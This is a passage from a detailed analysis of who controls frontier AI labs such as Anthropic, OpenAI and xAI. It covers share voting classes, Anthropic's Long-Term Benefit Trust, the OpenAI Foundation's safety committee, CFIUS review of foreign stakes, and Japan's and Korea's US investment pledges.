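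Outside shareholders could decide a general vote in two situations. The first is when a majority of the founders can't agree on how to use their share, in which case its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. This would be rare while all seven founders remain, because seven people can't split evenly on a yes-or-no question unless someone abstains. The second is that the founders' share disappears once fewer than three of them have belonged to the company that holds it for 90 days.

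Even then, a group of investors couldn't quickly replace the board. *Who controls powerful AI?* (Dastin and Kerber, 2026) reports that after the founders' share goes, the directors will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, so only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year. The trust would still elect most of the directors.

Investors have accepted similar terms elsewhere. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. Large funds have campaigned against such structures for years but have kept buying the shares. They have had some financial reason to do so. Insisting on equal votes would have ruled out many of the companies they most wanted to own, and shares in technology companies that listed with several classes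 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

### Which shares the foreign investors hold

TSMC Partners has the clearest position, since Zinner reports that all its shares are Class N, which are non-voting. Delaware law still lets holders of non-voting shares vote on some charter changes, such as one that would worsen the rights of their class. That protects TSMC's investment but gives it no say over a model. Class N shares generally become Class A shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, who then gets the voting rights that TSMC lacks.

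GIC, Temasek, the Qatar Investment Authority and the two Canadian pension funds probably hold Class A shares, because Anthropic describes the holders of Class N as primarily strategic business partners. This is an inference, because US rules require a prospectus to name an investor only if it owns more than 5% of a class of voting shares, and GIC's stake is well below that. Samsung and SK hynix might hold either class, though Anthropic called them strategic infrastructure partners when they invested, which sounds more like Class N.

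The distinction between Class A shares, which carry votes, and Class N shares, which don't, has little practical importance while the founders' share exists, because Class A holders can still be outvoted. Their votes do publicly show how much support a proposal has among shareholders who aren't founders. A board could ignore 80% of those shareholders, but it might not want to.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

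Since February 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, has had the right to elect the other four directors on Anthropic's board. The trust has positions for five trustees, one of which was vacant at the listing. Anthropic says it created the trust because being a public benefit corporation doesn't by itself make directors accountable to anyone except shareholders.

When it announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former US Federal Reserve chairman, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity and are independent of management and investors. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors by majority vote, so an investor can't buy a place on the trust or vote for a trustee. They must tell the board's nominating committee about an appointment in advance, and Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and co-founder, sits on that committee. The listing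 rules usually require a committee of independent directors, but Nasdaq exempts companies where another party controls the election of the board.

Accounts of the trust's power differ. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes a trust that can block important company decisions under undisclosed terms. Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later, as an exhibit to its registration statement. According to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the registration statement explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts can be true if the trustees exercise their power through the directors they elect. Four of the seven directors can block almost anything that needs the board's approval. The trustees can replace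 those directors but can't give them orders about a particular model.

The charter also entitles trustees to advance notice of key actions that may materially affect the company's business or organisation, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the company's shares. Transferring a model to another organisation is different from launching it to customers, so these examples don't establish a right to hear about every release, though the trustees may well hear about releases from the directors they chose. Investors can't appoint the trustees who hold this safety-related right to information.

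Investors may once have had a way around the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June, citing a paper that compared the two labs, that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. loops found no such mechanism in the pre-listing charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was then private. Mowshowitz, who read the October filing closely, describes a different override, in which the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, the listing moved the decisive votes away from investors. Employees vote through Class E shares. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that holders forfeit these shares if they go to work for a rival.

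Mowshowitz describes the trust as a good-governance body rather than an AI safety body. When Anthropic filed, the trust's four members were Bernanke, a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank and a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. The board has a committee on safety and risk, whose members at the time were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. An investor could write to the trust or the committee about a safety concern, but neither would have to answer.

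### What investors lost when Anthropic listed

Anthropic's investors had more formal power while the company was private. Holders of the voting preferred shares sold in its funding rounds elected one of the seven directors, Yasmin Razavi of Spark, an early backer of Anthropic. Ordinary shareholders elected two more and the trust elected four. The founders now use their share to choose who fills the investors' former seat. Razavi could stay on the board, but only with the founders' consent.

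Her position once carried a limited power to block decisions. loops reports that earlier versions of the charter required either 61% of the directors or the investors' director to approve matters on a private list. If she refused, five directors on a full board of seven had to approve. The charter in force just before the listing no longer had this rule, although issuing some kinds of new shares without her approval could still trigger protections against dilution. According to loops, a private contract, the investors' rights agreement, probably gave her further powers.

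An investors' rights agreement is the main contract between a start-up and the funds that back it. Anthropic filed its agreement among the 33 exhibits to its registration statement. Most American start-ups begin from the National Venture Capital Association's model form. Under that form, investors above a certain size, called major investors, get annual and quarterly accounts and a budget, and can visit the company and question its officers. They also get a chance to buy part of any new share issue. An investor may negotiate an observer seat. The form also has space for a list of actions that need approval from the director the investors choose, typically taking on large debts, changing the line of business, and hiring or dismissing executives. The standard form doesn't cover the release of a dangerous model, but a lab could add it to the list.

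The model form ends most of these rights just before an initial public offering. Investors normally keep the right to make the company register their shares for sale to the public. If Anthropic's agreement follows the usual pattern, GIC and Ontario Teachers' lost most of their contractual rights in November 2026, including access to private accounts, and now get the same quarterly reports as everybody else. They can now sell their shares more easily.

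Delaware law gives shareholders a few information rights that don't depend on a contract. A shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can ask to inspect board minutes and the papers that directors received. The state narrowed this right in 2025, mostly to formal records such as these, and private companies often persuade investors to waive it. A public benefit corporation must also send its shareholders a statement at least every two years on how it has promoted its public purpose. Given Anthropic's purpose, this is one of the few information rights that bear directly on safety, though the company decides how much detail to include.

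Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to balance profit against the public purpose. They need at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. GIC's stake is worth several thousand times the second amount. But the courts will uphold a decision if the directors were informed and had no personal interest in it, and if a person of sound judgement could have approved it. A lab that ran its safety tests, discussed the results and released the model anyway would usually meet that standard.

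### What a listed company can tell an investor in private

The listing also restricts what the company can tell investors privately. Under Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000, a listed company that gives an investor material private information, meaning facts a reasonable investor would probably consider important, generally has to make it public too. It must do so at the same time if the disclosure was intentional, and within about a day if it was accidental.

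If Anthropic's finance chief told GIC that a new model had failed a safety test and would launch three months late, Anthropic would have to make the news public, because the delay would cost a lot of revenue. If GIC asked how the company's published safety policy worked, or argued that it was too weak, Anthropic could discuss the policy without announcing anything. The SEC's staff have confirmed that the rule doesn't stop directors from meeting shareholders privately, so investors can still say what they like to a lab, although the lab can tell them much less in return.

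The rule has an exception for a person who expressly agrees to keep the information confidential. GIC could sign such an agreement and hear about the failed test, but insider-trading law would then bar it from selling its Anthropic shares based on the news. In practice it would have to stop trading until the information became public or went out of date. This is a drawback for a shareholder whose votes can't change a result, because selling is one of the few threats it has left. Many large funds refuse private information for this reason.

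Suppliers are better placed than small shareholders to learn about a lab's plans. A chipmaker may need to know years ahead how much computing power a lab plans to use, and it normally signs a confidentiality agreement to find out. Samsung may therefore learn more about Anthropic's plans by selling it memory than GIC does by owning 1% of the company, though what Samsung learns will mostly concern chips.

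### OpenAI's Foundation and the attorneys general

OpenAI remained private through Anthropic's listing. The International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence IPOs shift the paradigm*, written before Anthropic went public, reports that both companies had filed draft listing documents confidentially with the SEC. This procedure lets the SEC comment on a prospectus before investors and journalists can see it, but the company must publish it at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares. A public version of OpenAI's filing would show its agreements with SoftBank, as Anthropic's exhibits show its agreements with Google and Amazon.

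Until October 2025, a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and investors held claims to capped profits. In that month's recapitalisation, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, the business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary equity. Microsoft received about 27%, slightly more than the Foundation, and employees and other investors received about 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant that gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold after fifteen years.

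Investors gained an unlimited share of the profits, but the Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them. This power comes from a special class of stock, not from how much of the company the Foundation owns, so selling more shares to SoftBank doesn't weaken it. The special stock is reportedly called Class N, though at Anthropic the same letter marks shares with almost no votes.

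The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, could have challenged the recapitalisation in court. They agreed not to in return for a set of conditions, several of which concern safety directly:

- On safety and security questions, OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the company's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety and security committee of the Foundation can require changes to a model, and can halt its release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
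- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on OpenAI Group's. He can attend all of OpenAI Group's board meetings and receives the directors' papers.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

On paper, OpenAI's terms go further than Anthropic's. The OpenAI Foundation chooses the whole board, while Anthropic's trust chooses four of seven directors. OpenAI also has a named committee with explicit power to stop a release. Under the first condition, if an investor such as SoftBank objected that a safety delay would cost it billions, the directors would have to disregard the objection.

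Largely the same people run both bodies, which weakens the Foundation's oversight. At the recapitalisation, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on OpenAI Group's board, so the Foundation's directors would mostly be supervising themselves. Formal control has also failed at OpenAI before. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls that the directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and that he returned within days, after employees revolted and investors pressed heavily for his return.

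Investors might also weaken the conditions without casting a vote. A critic told Fortune he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement, should the structure make it hard to list at a reasonable valuation. If buyers offered less for shares because the company can put safety ahead of profit, they would give OpenAI a reason to ask, though the attorneys general could refuse. The buyers wouldn't need to coordinate or even hold a view about safety.

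OpenAI's other shareholders may have votes on matters such as a merger or sale of the company, which Delaware law normally puts to shareholders. These votes don't affect when OpenAI releases a model.

### SoftBank without a seat

SoftBank has neither a director nor an observer on OpenAI's board, according to press reports from May 2026 that trace back to Bloomberg. By then it had supplied close to a third of the money OpenAI had raised. The reports fit what OpenAI and the attorneys general have published, since the Foundation appoints every director and no public condition reserves a seat for an investor. They don't show whether SoftBank ever asked for a seat.

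Microsoft took an observer seat at OpenAI after Altman's return in November 2023 and gave it up in July 2024, while competition authorities were examining the relationship between the two companies. OpenAI then said it would keep its main partners and investors informed through regular meetings instead. An investor without a seat may therefore still learn a good deal, but the company chooses what to share and can stop sharing it.

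SoftBank describes itself as OpenAI's partner as well as a shareholder. Son chairs Stargate, and the two companies have a joint venture that sells OpenAI's products to Japanese businesses, so their executives are in regular contact. SoftBank's directors must also have seen some information about OpenAI before they approved the $30 billion investment in February 2026. SoftBank has to value its OpenAI shares every quarter, though it could base part of that valuation on the price of the latest share sale. With $64.6 billion at stake, it very likely has a contractual right to see OpenAI's accounts. Because OpenAI's shares aren't listed, Regulation FD doesn't bar OpenAI from briefing SoftBank privately.

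So the lack of a board seat affects when SoftBank learns things and what it can do about them more than what it learns. An observer can object in the room before the board decides, whereas Son can telephone Altman but has no right to be told that a decision is coming.

SoftBank's 2025 investment in OpenAI initially took the form of a convertible interest right, a custom contractual claim that would turn into equity when a specified event took place. OpenAI's business was then still a limited liability company with capped profits and had no ordinary shares to sell. Start-ups often raise money in a similar way before they have set a share price. Until the claim converts, its holder has whatever rights the contract lists and few of the protections that company law gives shareholders. The holder also has a strong interest in the event that triggers conversion, which for OpenAI was the recapitalisation.

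That gave SoftBank some influence over the form of the company while the conversion was pending. Once its claims had become stock, SoftBank had a larger stake than the other shareholders but, like them, could not appoint a director. The preferred shares it bought in 2026 probably also give it the right to be repaid before common shareholders if the company is sold or fails. SoftBank would lose that right when those shares convert to common stock at a listing.

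### A comparison with xAI

xAI, the lab that makes the Grok models, shows what foreign investors get where no trust or foundation exists. The Qatar Investment Authority, MGX and the Saudi company Kingdom Holding all bought into it, and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, said that it had invested $3 billion shortly before SpaceX took xAI over in February 2026. These investors now own shares in a company that also launches rockets and runs a satellite network. Their stake in the AI business is a fraction of what it was, and a vote on SpaceX's affairs is an even blunter way to influence a model.

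Elon Musk controls SpaceX, and reportedly had about 42% of its shares and 79% of its votes before its merger with xAI. According to CNBC, xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024, so its directors no longer had a stated public purpose to weigh against profit. A Gulf investor that persuaded Musk to be more or less careful wouldn't have to persuade anybody else. It would face seven founders and a board mostly chosen by the trustees at Anthropic, and the Foundation and two attorneys general at OpenAI. These extra bodies hinder investors who push a lab towards caution as much as those who push it towards recklessness.

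### What private agreements could still hide

Investors often sign side letters, separate contracts that give one investor extra rights that may not appear in the company's published charter. A common type, the management rights letter, lets a fund consult the company's executives and inspect its books. Since 2024, Delaware law has also expressly allowed a company to give a shareholder a veto over certain actions by contract, without putting it in the charter.

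Anthropic has less room than OpenAI to keep such a promise secret. A listed company must file its material contracts, and it may redact only terms that are immaterial and that it treats as private. Rijo lists some of what Anthropic withheld: chip prices, the revenue targets attached to Google's funding, the capacity figures attached to Amazon's, and several conversion prices. All of these are commercial terms concerning American suppliers. An investor's veto over the release of a model would plainly be material, so Anthropic would legally have to disclose it, but it could leave out a letter that promised GIC a yearly meeting with its safety staff, or help with an office in Singapore.

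OpenAI could have promised investors much more than it has made public. SoftBank might have regular access to OpenAI's accounts, advance notice of new share sales or a right to approve a merger, and MGX might have terms of its own. A secret veto on safety decisions is less likely, because it would conflict with the authority that the attorneys general required OpenAI to give the Foundation's committee.

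The table shows the rights held as of early December 2026. "None known" means that no public document or report shows such a right. The last two rows are for comparison, since neither body is an outside investor.

| Investor | Vote | Seat | Information | Veto | Safety-related right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (OpenAI) | None in choosing the board; other votes not disclosed | No director or observer, according to press reports | Terms not disclosed; regular contact as a partner | None known | Can sue over the public purpose, with poor prospects |
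| MGX (OpenAI) | None in choosing the board; other votes not disclosed | None known | Not disclosed | None known | None known |
| GIC (Anthropic) | About 0.75% of the general vote, if it holds Class A | None known | Public reports; limited inspection of records | None known | Can sue over the public purpose, with poor prospects |
| Temasek, Qatar Investment Authority, MGX, Canadian pension funds (Anthropic) | Probably Class A; amounts not disclosed | None known | Same as GIC | None known | Same as GIC, if the stake is worth $2 million |
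| TSMC Partners (Anthropic) | None on general matters | None known | Same as GIC, plus anything it learns through business dealings | Class vote on some charter changes | Same as GIC |
| Gulf holders of xAI (now SpaceX) | Small beside Musk's | None known | Not disclosed | None known | None known |
| *Long-Term Benefit Trust (Anthropic)* | Elects four of seven directors | Through those directors | Advance notice of certain key actions | Indirect, through the board | Can replace directors who neglect the mission |
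| *OpenAI Foundation (OpenAI)* | Appoints and removes all directors | Through those directors | Safety committee's chair attends board meetings | Through its safety committee | Committee can halt a release |

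## Law and trade agreements: what a foreign investor may ask for

Neither SoftBank nor GIC is known to have a board or observer seat at a lab. Competition among investors may help explain this, but American law also gives foreign investors a reason not to ask for a seat. A foreign investor may have to put its deal through a national security review if it wants a board seat, technical information or a say in decisions, but usually doesn't if it wants only a return.

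### How a small stake comes under review

CFIUS, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, is a group of government departments that the Treasury chairs. It can clear a foreign investment, attach conditions to it, or ask the president to block it or to order the investor to sell. CFIUS originally reviewed only deals that could give a foreigner control of an American business. A 2018 law added some smaller stakes, which the Federal Register's *Provisions Pertaining to Certain Investments in the United States by Foreign Persons* (2020) describes as non-controlling investments that give the investor access to certain information, certain rights or involvement in decisions.

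The rules on smaller stakes apply only to a "TID" (technology, infrastructure and data) business. A company qualifies if it develops critical technologies (mostly those under US export controls), performs certain functions for critical infrastructure, or holds sensitive personal data about Americans. Holding health or financial details about more than a million people is usually enough to meet the data criterion. OpenAI and Anthropic almost certainly meet it, since so many people tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts. Their best models may also count as critical technologies, since the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic in June 2026.

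Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, a minority stake in such a business is a "covered investment" if it gives a foreign investor any one of these:

- "access to any material nonpublic technical information" that the business holds
- a seat or observer seat on the board, or the right to nominate someone for one
- involvement in important decisions about critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, "other than through voting of shares".

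The regulation sets no minimum percentage, so even a 0.1% stake in a lab is a covered investment if it comes with an observer seat. A 9% stake with none of these rights is not covered. The votes attached to GIC's Anthropic shares are not among these rights. A right to see the lab's accounts would not qualify either, because the definition of technical information excludes financial results.

The rule on decisions matters most for safety. It covers any right to give input on a final decision or to advise the person who makes it, including a decision to release a critical technology. If a lab's model is a critical technology, a contract that entitles a foreign fund to be consulted before the model's release would bring the fund's stake under review. Anyone may write to the lab with an opinion, so a fund that only does this has no such right.

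An example in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, describes an investor whose stake is not a covered investment and so falls outside the rules. The investor puts money into a fund that owns part of a company. It sits on an advisory board at the fund, but it has no access to the company's technical information, no board rights at the company and no say in its decisions.

CFIUS can still review any deal that might give a foreign investor control, which it defines broadly as the power to decide important matters. Stakes of 10% or less are exempt from this test if the investor is purely passive. SoftBank's 13% stake in OpenAI is too large for that exemption, but it would be hard to argue that SoftBank controls the company, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints its directors.

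Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. Investors file because clearance normally protects them from a later order to sell, and because CFIUS can open a review itself if they don't. CFIUS responds to a short declaration within 30 days. A full notice starts a 45-day review, which can lead to a 45-day investigation. In extraordinary cases CFIUS can add 15 days, and the president has another 15 to decide, for a total of 120 days. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a filing for some deals, including a covered investment in a company that would need permission to export its critical technology to the investor. An investor that fails to make a required filing can be fined up to $5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater.

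Investors can shorten the process by giving up rights. When G42, the Abu Dhabi company that helped found MGX, was buying into the American AI chipmaker Cerebras, the two companies changed the terms so that G42 would get non-voting shares. CFIUS cleared the deal in March 2025.

### Which countries get easier treatment

The rules on minority stakes exempt "excepted investors", who come from a few close allies. The Treasury listed Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom as eligible countries in 2020 and added New Zealand in 2022. Japan, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are not on the list. An excepted investor can take an observer seat at a lab without its stake counting as a covered investment, though CFIUS can still review a deal that would give it control.

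President Trump's America First Investment Policy, a February 2025 memorandum, promised other allies a quicker process. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Gibson Dunn Discusses CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026) describes the process it ordered as an expedited route with objective standards for allied investment in advanced technology. Pillsbury's *Treasury Request CFIUS Known Investor Program* notes that the policy explicitly includes sovereign funds and that investors must avoid partnerships with US adversaries. The memorandum also welcomed passive investment from all countries, meaning stakes without board seats, governance rights or access to technical information.

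The Treasury is turning this into the Known Investor Program, under which CFIUS would vet frequent investors in advance instead of starting afresh with each deal. The Treasury announced the idea in May 2025 and, as Sidley's *U.S. Treasury Publishes Its Proposal* (2026) describes, asked for public comments on a design in February 2026. Hughes Hubbard's *CFIUS Seeks Public Input on Proposed Known Investor Program* lists the proposed tests: a history of dealing with CFIUS, a clean compliance record, and limited ties to adversary countries through owners, managers, staff and suppliers. The tests don't formally restrict the programme to particular countries, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *Treasury Seeks Public Input on CFIUS Known Investor Program* (2026).

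SoftBank, GIC and Temasek are natural candidates because they invest often in the United States. The Gulf funds are too, but business with China could count against them. After American officials raised concerns about its links to China, G42 said in 2024 that it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies.

None of these investors has been able to use the fast track yet. *US expects to introduce fast-track foreign investment next year, official says* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reported in September that it should arrive in 2027. The programme would give investors a faster answer but would not change which rights trigger a review.

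### A Canadian pension fund buys 1% of a lab

Suppose a Canadian pension fund pays $15 billion for 1% of a lab and gets ordinary votes but no other rights. It would not have made a covered investment and would not have to file anything. The same would be true of a Singaporean or Qatari fund.

A year later, the lab gives the fund an observer seat. The fund hasn't bought another share, but the 2018 law treats a change in a foreign investor's rights as a separate transaction, according to a proposed rule published on GovInfo. A Singaporean fund would now have a covered investment. If the lab had critical technology that it needed permission to export to that fund, the fund would also have to file at least 30 days before taking the seat.

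The Canadian fund has nothing to file if it is an excepted investor, but being Canadian isn't enough to qualify. Among other tests, at least three-quarters of its directors and board observers must be nationals of the United States or of the four exempt countries. A fund with twelve directors, four of them French or Japanese, would fail this test and be in the same position as the Singaporean fund.

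The fund then asks for the results of the lab's safety tests. Under CFIUS rules, technical information is mainly knowledge needed to design, develop, test or make a critical technology. A summary showing that a model failed a test for help with biological weapons probably wouldn't qualify. The full test set might, especially if it came with details of the model's training and the prompts that got past its safeguards. A Singaporean fund that wanted to stay outside the rules could ask for the summary and turn down an observer seat.

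CFIUS's rules on minority investments still don't cover the Canadian fund, but other laws may. Giving controlled technical information to a foreigner counts as an export, even inside the United States, so the lab would have to check whether it needed a licence, though most exports to Canada don't need one. If the lab were publicly traded, Regulation FD and the insider-trading rules would also apply.

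American investment law is therefore less of a deterrent to a Canadian fund that wants a safety observer than to GIC or MGX. Neither Ontario Teachers' nor CPP Investments is known to have asked for one.

### The tax exemption for foreign governments

State-owned funds also have a tax reason to remain passive. Section 892 of the US tax code exempts foreign governments from tax on most income from American shares and bonds. The exemption doesn't cover income from a commercial business that the government controls, including dividends and gains from selling the business. A government controls a business here if it owns at least half of it or has any other interest that gives it "effective control".

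The Treasury's older regulations, from 1988, gave funds little guidance on how much influence counts as effective control. In December 2025 it issued final regulations on what counts as commercial activity and, separately, proposed a fuller test of effective control. The proposed test is whether a government's shares, loans, contracts and other ties together give it control over operational, managerial, board-level or investor-level decisions. The proposal isn't binding until the Treasury makes it final, but funds negotiating long-term investments have reason to plan for it. An observer seat alone should not count as control, since an observer makes no decisions, but a set of vetoes over budgets, dividends and the hiring of executives might.

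The exemption saves little tax for a fund that owns 1% of a lab. The United States normally withholds 30% of dividends paid to foreign investors, and Singapore has no income tax treaty that would lower the rate. If Anthropic paid a 1% dividend, GIC's stake of about $15 billion would earn $150 million a year, and losing the exemption would cost GIC $45 million a year. But fast-growing technology companies rarely pay dividends, and the United States generally doesn't tax foreigners' gains on ordinary shares. The exemption is worth more to a fund investing in data centres, which should produce regular income. The United States also has special rules for taxing foreigners' gains on companies that mainly own American property.

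### Limits at home

Canadian pension rules stop funds from owning shares that carry more than 30% of the votes for a company's directors. The cap has no practical effect at the frontier labs. A fund would have to buy about 60% of Anthropic's Class A shares to reach 30% of the general vote, and OpenAI's investors have no votes for directors. In December 2024 the federal government proposed lifting the cap for investments in Canadian companies, which would leave it in place for American ones.

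Trustees' duties affect what a pension fund may ask for. Ontario law requires the people who run a pension plan to manage its money as carefully as a prudent person would manage someone else's property. The best-known case on trustees' motives is the English case *Cowan v Scargill* (1984), in which trustees from the miners' union wanted their pension scheme to stop investing abroad and in industries that competed with coal. The judge ruled that trustees must put the members' interests first, which normally means their financial interests.

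A trustee could readily justify asking a lab for better safety testing because an accident could wipe out the value of the lab's shares. It would be much harder to justify asking the lab to delay a profitable and legally safe product for the good of the world. Ontario requires pension plans to state whether and how they take environmental, social and governance factors into account, so the law clearly lets trustees consider these factors, though it doesn't oblige them to.

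Japan's Banking Act generally stops a bank and its subsidiaries from holding more than 5% of the votes in another Japanese company. It wouldn't stop a Japanese bank from buying 6% of OpenAI, although American law has a similar limit, also with exceptions, for foreign banks with US branches. The Japanese rule does limit Japanese banks' stakes in SoftBank, so any influence they have there has to come mostly from lending.

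### Japan's $550 billion

Two Asian governments have also promised the United States money directly. In July 2025 Japan agreed to invest $550 billion there, and in return Trump accepted a 15% tariff on Japanese goods instead of the 25% he had threatened. The *Memorandum of Understanding* from Japan's Cabinet Secretariat, which the two governments signed that September, sets out the terms. The money is for industries such as energy, semiconductors and AI, and is separate from SoftBank's purchases of OpenAI shares.

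The US president chooses the projects. A committee chaired by the US commerce secretary recommends them after consulting a second committee with members from both countries. Japan then has at least 45 business days to pay. Each project gets its own company, which the United States or its nominee manages. The memorandum rules out fiduciary duties, so the manager has no legal duty to look after Japan's interests as a fund manager would a client's.

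Japan puts in the money, but the two countries split the cash from each project equally until each has received a set amount, roughly what a lender would be due in interest and repayments. After that, the United States gets 90%. Suppose Japan puts $10 billion into a power plant that should last at least 20 years, and the agreed interest rate is 5%. In the first year the set amount is $500 million of interest plus $500 million of repayment, or $1 billion for each country. Before US taxes, the split would be as follows.

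| Cash the plant pays out in its first year | Japan gets | United States gets |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| $2 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion |
| $3 billion | $1.1 billion | $1.9 billion |
| $3 billion, after Japan has refused to fund another project | $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion |

The plant has to pay out $2 billion before Japan gets what an ordinary lender would have received from the first $1 billion. Any shortfall carries over to later years.

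The last row of the table shows the penalty if Japan refuses to fund a project. Japan may refuse "in its sole discretion", but it then loses the interest part of its set amount until the United States has gained as much as Japan withheld. The table assumes that the penalty applies to projects Japan has already funded, which is the natural reading of the text. If Japan refused to pay $1 billion, the penalty would last between two and three years.

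The president may also raise tariffs on Japanese goods to any rate he chooses. The Japan Times called this a "boomerang" clause. Higher tariffs are a much bigger threat than the lost interest. Japan sells the United States roughly $140 billion of goods a year, so raising the tariff from 15% to 25% would add about $14 billion a year in duties if trade stayed the same, though American buyers would pay part of that.

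The memorandum is not legally binding, and either government can end it with written notice. Japan's real protection is that the United States says it does not intend to raise tariffs while Japan keeps paying.

### Korea's $350 billion

South Korea made a similar bargain. According to the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025), Korea pledged $150 billion for shipbuilding and $200 billion for other strategic investments in exchange for a 15% tariff on most goods. The two governments signed the memorandum on 14 November 2025. The Korea Times (2025) reported that Korea would pay the $200 billion in cash instalments. The deal caps these at $20 billion a year to protect Korea's currency, so the payments will take at least a decade, whereas Japan's programme runs only until January 2029.

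According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Understanding the $350 Billion MOU Putting Seoul Under Pressure* (2026), the US president again selects the projects under Korea's deal, and the United States receives 90% of the returns after the projects break even. The paper also says that the threat of tariffs enforces the deal. Korea got some safeguards. The Asia Business Daily's *Memorandum of Understanding on US-Korea Strategic Investment* reports that the American committee may recommend only "commercially reasonable" investments and must first consult a committee that Korea's industry minister chairs.

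### The power plants so far

Japan's largest project is a set of gas power plants for AI data centres. *Regarding the First Batch of Projects under the Japan-U.S. Strategic Investment Initiative* (2026), from Japan's economy ministry (METI), puts the cost at about $33.3 billion. The other two projects in the first batch, for synthetic diamonds and oil exports, cost $2.7 billion together. The second batch, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) announced in March, includes small nuclear reactors. By September, AI and semiconductor manufacturing were the leading candidates for a third batch, according to Financial News (2026).

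The gas plants would be at Portsmouth, Ohio, where the government once enriched uranium. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026), SB Energy, a SoftBank company, plans to use the Japanese money for 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation and to build a 10-gigawatt data centre beside it. The department did not say which lab, if any, would use the data centre.

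Korea's first comparable project is a $22.3 billion gas plant in Encinal, Texas, with a capacity of about 6.5 gigawatts. It would supply only the data centres built next to it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Korea and the United States Announce Historic Strategic Investment Projects* (2026), a joint announcement by the two governments on 30 September.

These are mostly plans. 金融界's *美日传大消息！路透：摩根大通等银行拟助力日本5500亿美元对美投资融资* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report from July, says Japan had announced projects worth over $100 billion, but lenders had committed only about $2.2 billion to the first batch, or 6% of its cost. About a third of that commitment came from a Japanese state bank and the rest from Japan's three largest commercial banks, which had warned the government that borrowing dollars long-term was expensive for them. American banks, including JPMorgan, were close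 to agreeing to help with the financing.

### Who has influence over whom

On paper, the agreements give the US government power over Japan and South Korea. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote that under Japan's agreement Trump would "literally direct these investments", Fibre2Fashion reported. In January 2026 Trump also threatened to raise tariffs on Korean goods, saying Korea hadn't kept its promises, but he then backed down.

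The Japanese government describes a partnership. METI says that the two countries "concurred" on the first projects after talks at several levels, and it emphasises orders for Japanese firms such as Toshiba and Hitachi. The memorandum supports METI on the orders, since the US is to prefer Japanese suppliers to other foreign ones where feasible. But METI's account doesn't contradict Lutnick's on the main point. When Reuters reported that Washington had sent Tokyo a list of candidate projects, METI replied that either side's ideas could be raised or dropped in the talks. That is probably true of the talks, but the president still makes the final choice. The IELP Blog's *Have the Japanese turned investment lemons into investment project lemonade?* (2025) asked whether Japanese officials would have an equal say, which the signed text does not give them.

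Tokyo and Seoul have some bargaining power because they still hold most of the money. A US president who wants to announce new power plants has reason to accept projects that Japanese banks will support, and Korea can object that a project isn't commercially reasonable. There is little sign that either government has used this power to win anything except better financial terms and more orders for its own companies. Japan's slow funding seems to be due more to the cost of dollars than to negotiating tactics, since Reuters's sources said Tokyo was eager to show progress.

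None of this gives either government any rights over OpenAI or Anthropic, and the Japanese memorandum has no terms on AI safety. Japan could still raise it in the joint committee, which is supposed to hear each country's "strategic and legal considerations". It could ask, for example, that any lab using Portsmouth's electricity meet a testing standard. The American side could ignore the request, and Japan would risk the tariffs if it then withheld its money.

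SoftBank gains more from the arrangement than the Japanese government does. It gets a huge power supply that Japanese lenders are meant to finance. An SB Energy affiliate is also leasing the federal land for the data centre, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Department of Energy is Ensuring Affordable Energy Access in Ohio*. If a lab comes to rely on that site, SoftBank will have new leverage over it. But SoftBank will also depend on the US government as its landlord, and on a president who can choose which projects Japan is asked to fund next.

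## Loan terms and market prices: what lenders can require and who depends on whom

SoftBank borrowed much of the money it put into OpenAI. The Information reported that by August 2026 SoftBank had paid for $54.6 billion of OpenAI shares with loans and asset sales. Its lenders, several of them Japanese, could have set conditions before any of that money reached OpenAI. Banks also lend to the companies that build OpenAI's data centres, and those lenders can influence whether the computers get switched on.

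### How bank loans reached OpenAI

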